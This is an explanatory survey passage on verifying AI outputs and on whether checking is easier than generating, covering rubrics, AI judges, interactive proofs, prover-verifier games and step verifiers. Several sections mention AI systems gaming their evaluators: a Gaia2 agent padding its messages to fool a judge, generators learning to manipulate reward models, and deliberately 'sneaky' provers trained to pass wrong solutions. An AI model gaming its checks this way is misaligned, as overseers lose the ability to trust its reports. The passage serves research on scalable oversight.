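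so the rounds add *βd* log *k*. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.25 and *d* = 10, a single round improves quality by 4.2 and four rounds improve it by 7.7.

This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and it must fail for large *k*, where the formula implies that ever shorter rounds would give unlimited quality. Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment with a scoring model updated on real outcomes is consistent with it, but the new information in that experiment was correct. New ratings from people who can't check the answers would repeat the same mistakes on new text.

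### Correcting a known bias

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward directly. They consider all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, and identify the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. They show that training can reach this model by subtracting a calculated penalty from the scores of agreeing answers. In the Great Wall example, the penalty is one point, which cancels the advantage and brings agreement back to 20%. The method does not remove the starting model's sycophancy, and it needs a reliable way to recognise agreement. It also only removes a bias that somebody has already identified.

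### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of criteria. For a question about a persistent headache, it might give two points for asking how long the pain has lasted, five for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, and three for avoiding a firm diagnosis. A language model checks the response against each item, and the total is the reward. Flattery earns no points unless an item rewards it. A doctor can also read the list and object to it, which nobody can do with a reward model's parameters.

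DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level marking scheme for proofs is a simple rubric, and training on it produced gold-medal results. But a language model still has to apply it, and the agent in *Gaia2* that filled its messages with meaningless code showed how such a judge can fail. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list rubric grading and learned reward models among the evaluators that a generator can learn to manipulate. They add that replacing human raters with AI judges makes feedback cheaper to collect but passes on the judge's blind spots and biases.

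The list can also leave something out. An answer to the headache question could meet all three criteria, recommend a dangerous dose of painkillers, and still get ten out of ten.

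## Whether checking is easier than producing

A verifier can supervise a generator more capable than itself only if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Researchers disagree about how often that is true. The dispute matters most for work that people want to give AI systems because they can't do it themselves.

### The case for an asymmetry

Complexity theory formalizes the claim that checking is easier than producing with the class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. If P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe, some of these problems have no fast method of solution. Similarly, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, and a diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook.

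Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, extended the claim to research in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to AI safety, and Christiano replied that verification is much easier than generation in nearly every field of practical research and development. He also thinks AI assistants can help a human checker by pointing out flaws, arguing opposite sides or dividing a question into smaller ones, which leaves the person with easier judgements to make.

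In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good answer is, the check is quick, it can run on many answers at once, its results closely match the quality of the answers, and it ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. AlphaEvolve's problems mostly meet these conditions. Wei doesn't claim that every task does, and an essay full of plausible but false statements takes longer to check than to write. But people can sometimes make checking easier by doing work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or a test suite.

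### The case against

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that buyers miss flaws they don't know to look for. One example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm air from outside into the rest of the home. The buyer feels a cold breeze and is satisfied. A thermometer in the next room would reveal the flaw, but the buyer would have to think of putting one there. Wentworth expects the problem to be worse when people buy research on a question they don't understand, because they can't tell which results deserve a reward. Christiano disputed how much the air conditioner's flaw matters.

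The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that for coding agents, reliable checking has become harder than producing code, because models now write complex programs easily. The team wants verifiers that are fast enough for training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, but finds that most methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests are fast and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges are fast and cover more of it, but a strong generator can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit but too slow.

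These arguments are partly about different tasks. Given the claim that 391 is not prime, a verifier might multiply the supplied factors 17 and 23, judge the claim without being given any factors, or decide whether the specification should require both factors to exceed 1. NP concerns only the first task. The Qwen team's argument is mostly about the third, and Wentworth's is about buyers who have no justification they can check and may not know what to ask for.

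### Checking a justification

The generator's ability makes no difference to the multiplication. A brilliant generator can't make 13 × 27 equal 391.

A justification can also make an otherwise impossible check easy. The halting problem is undecidable, and the Qwen team cites a more general result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do. These results apply to a verifier that receives only the program. If the generator also supplies a formal proof that its program halts, a proof checker can verify the proof.

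When the justification is ordinary prose, the generator's ability does affect how reliably a verifier can check it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models check solutions from weaker and stronger generators in three subjects. To keep the comparison fair, they measured false acceptances only on problems that every generator had sometimes got wrong. The verifiers accepted most right answers from every generator, but rejected far fewer wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect. Strong generators tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Iyengar's finding that test suites accept more of a strong model's wrong programs fits this pattern.

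*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) cites a statistical limit that helps to explain this. If half of the solutions are right, any verifier is wrong at least

(1 − *T*)/2

of the time. *T* measures how much right and wrong solutions differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never look alike. Suppose three in ten wrong solutions contradict themselves, and the verifier can't distinguish the rest from right ones. Then *T* is 0.3, and the best verifier errs 35% of the time. If a better generator contradicts itself in only one wrong solution in ten, the figure rises to 45%. A valid proof and an invalid one always differ somewhere, so a more skilled verifier can do better by detecting more of the differences.

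A model may also have trouble recognising its own errors. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two leading models to judge wrong programs that had passed MBPP's tests. The models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs, and even the best judge did much worse on these than on a weaker model's errors. The test covered only two models and one set of short tasks, which is too little to establish a general rule.

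### Judging an answer without a justification

People often use one model to mark another's answers, for example to rank new models without paying experts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly this can go when the judge is weaker than the models it marks. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and it marks other models by comparing their answers with its own:

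| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 80 questions the judge gets right | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong | 5 | 10 |
| True score | 85 | 90 |
| Judge's score | 95 | 90 |

On the last 20 questions, the judge marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so Model B gets the lower score even though it is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that when models differ in accuracy but all get right every question the judge gets right, such a judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

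A judge whose verdicts are usually right can still rank models incorrectly. If 85% of its verdicts are right, it can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart, but leading models often differ by two or three.

One remedy is to have experts mark a small sample, estimate the judge's bias from it, and subtract that bias from the judge's scores on the rest. With an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts, this reduces the number of expert marks needed for a given precision by a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² is at most one half whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model being evaluated, so the judge can save at most half of the expert marks.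 In the example above it saves about 1%. In their experiments, savings above half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

The theorem leaves open whether checking is easier than producing. Its limit applies only when the judge's verdicts are no more reliable than the model's answers, and a good justification can make the verdicts more reliable. But models can't be assumed to judge better than they answer. Zhang cites a 2026 comparison by Bandyopadhyay in which self-evaluation was worse than answering on three of four question-answering benchmarks.

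### Judging research proposals

A research proposal is harder to judge than an exam answer because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

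Even these experts often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards for preferences they reported with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which the confident, revised scores differ by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%.

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

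Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it matched only about four of the other 18, which looks more like a consistent difference in preference than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each answers it.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

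*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored research by its results instead. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computation for experiments, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The two benchmarks test different skills, so neither result refutes the other. But in *TasteVal* a model could learn from each experiment that its idea was bad, whereas in *TASTE* it had to judge the idea from its description.

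### Judging the specification

The Qwen team has measured how well an AI judge can compare a specification with what people asked for. The judge reads a coding task, explores the software, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. People had also answered both questions. The judge's F1 score, which falls with false alarms and missed cases, was 91 to 95 on whether the instructions are clear but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests match them. It did best on the second question when it was also given the original repair, which doesn't exist for new work.

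A stronger proof checker or test runner doesn't help when a program is judged by what the user wants. The Qwen team points out that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a program that violates one. A generator could help by finding inputs for which two readings of the request give different results. A user who has never thought about lists of even length can still say whether the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be 2.5 or 3.

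The same problem limits the delegation of research. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends giving AI systems, even untrusted ones, safety tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

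### Interactive proofs

Several designs try to keep checking easier than producing by making the generator do more of the work. The oldest are interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The verifier sends the generator questions chosen partly at random, so that the generator can't prepare its answers.

One such protocol shows that two graphs have different shapes, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Two graphs with 30 points each have more than 10^32 possible renamings, too many for the verifier to try one by one. Instead, they proceed as follows:

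1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames that graph's points at random and sends the result to the generator.
3. The generator says which graph the renamed copy came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts if every answer is right.

If the graphs have different shapes, a sufficiently powerful generator always answers correctly. If they have the same shape, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even the most powerful generator can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The cola test works the same way, but with taste instead of shape.

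Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover every problem a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length, including many problems with no known short certificates. But the generator may need an impractical amount of computation, and it must not learn the verifier's coin tosses in advance. The claim being checked also has to be mathematically exact, and nobody has a protocol for a claim such as that a research proposal is worth funding.

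### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as the generator in such proofs. They chose a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers.

For 391 and 299 the answer is 23. A generator can prove this by supplying the numbers −3 and 4. The verifier checks that 23 divides both 391 and 299, and that

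−3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23.

Because 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23, any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide 23. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 23, so the verifier doesn't have to search for one.

The model had 6.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
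| Records of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same records with intermediate steps added | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, but it lets a user find out whether a particular answer is right, which can't be learned from an average accuracy of 99.8%. In general, if the verifier accepts a share *β* of the model's answers, and accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most *s*, then at least a share *β* − *s* of all the model's answers are right.

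The guarantee comes from the verifier, which people have to write by hand and prove sound for each kind of task. The main training method also needs accepted proofs to learn from. For greatest common divisors, a centuries-old algorithm can produce them.

### Prover–verifier games

For tasks without a hand-written verifier, developers can train one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI to make solutions easier to check. They first trained a generator from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the generator's training.

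The researchers then trained the generator (the *prover*) together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The prover is then trained to be either "helpful", where it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, or "sneaky", where it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier trains on solutions from both, so it learns from the mistakes that earlier versions missed.

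Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were right. It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed. The verifiers did become harder to fool. After the initial round, new sneaky provers, trained separately, could not fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth could still be fooled until the fourth round.

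Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either result.

The method requires known correct answers, which determine whether a solution counts as helpful or sneaky. It also assumes that people can easily check what a small model can check. That held for grade-school mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show that it holds for research, where a convincing false argument may mislead both the model and people.

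### Learning to check each step

Theory can show how much data a trained verifier needs and when its guarantee fails. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a verifier that reads a solution step by step and reports the first error. Suppose the correct verifier is one of *H* candidates, and an expert has marked the first error in each training solution. To get an error rate of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

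(log *H* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

solutions and to choose any candidate that agrees with all the marks. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 1,840 solutions.

The guarantee holds only for solutions like those in the training data. If the verifier reports an error at step 5, the generator will naturally rewrite that step and try again. Because of the verifier's feedback, the rewritten solution no longer comes from the same source as the training data.

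One answer is to require the verifier to reject every faulty solution on most problems. Balcan and colleagues show how to learn such a verifier from a trusted source of correct solutions, if the number of possible steps is finite. But it may also reject valid solutions that the source would not produce. When problems have many correct solutions, meeting this requirement can also take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates, closer to a million than to 1,840.

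*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) allows a fixed number of false acceptances during training. The verifier judges whatever the generator writes, and an expert then corrects the verifier. The paper's theory gives the best possible trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections.

Allowing one false acceptance can greatly reduce the number of false rejections. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate verifiers, one of them correct. To avoid every false acceptance, the system must reject a step if even one remaining candidate rejects it. Each false rejection may eliminate only that candidate, so there can be 999 of them. Now allow one false acceptance, and reject a step only if at least 32 candidates reject it or all of them do. Every false rejection then eliminates at least 32 candidates. A false acceptance leaves at most 31, and the system then returns to the strict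 rule. There are at most 61 false rejections in total.

Checking each step can turn a weak generator into a strong one. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the generator gets each next step right only 10% of the time. It keeps proposing a step until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out:

| Verifier | Attempts allowed per step | Chance that the whole proof is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 10^20 |
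| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 90% |
| Rejects half of the right steps | 100 | 89% |
| Accepts 1% of the wrong steps | 50 | 17% |

If a verifier rejects half of the correct steps, doubling the attempts almost makes up for it. Accepting one wrong step in a hundred does much more damage, because every later step builds on the error. This is why Balcan and colleagues treat false acceptances separately from false rejections.

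They also prove that learning from recordings of an expert checking the generator's work can be much less effective than correcting the verifier as it works. If a verifier trained on recordings wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may then try something that is not in the recordings and contains an error the verifier has not learned to recognise.

The theory assumes that the correct verifier is among the candidates, that the generator has some chance of finding a right next step, and that an expert or a set of trusted solutions can supply corrections during training. Each step must also be checkable from the problem and the steps before it. This suits algebra better than a research plan, where an early choice may only prove wrong a year later. The verifier checks only whether each step is valid, so a generator could pass every check by restating the problem or earlier steps, without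 getting closer to a solution.
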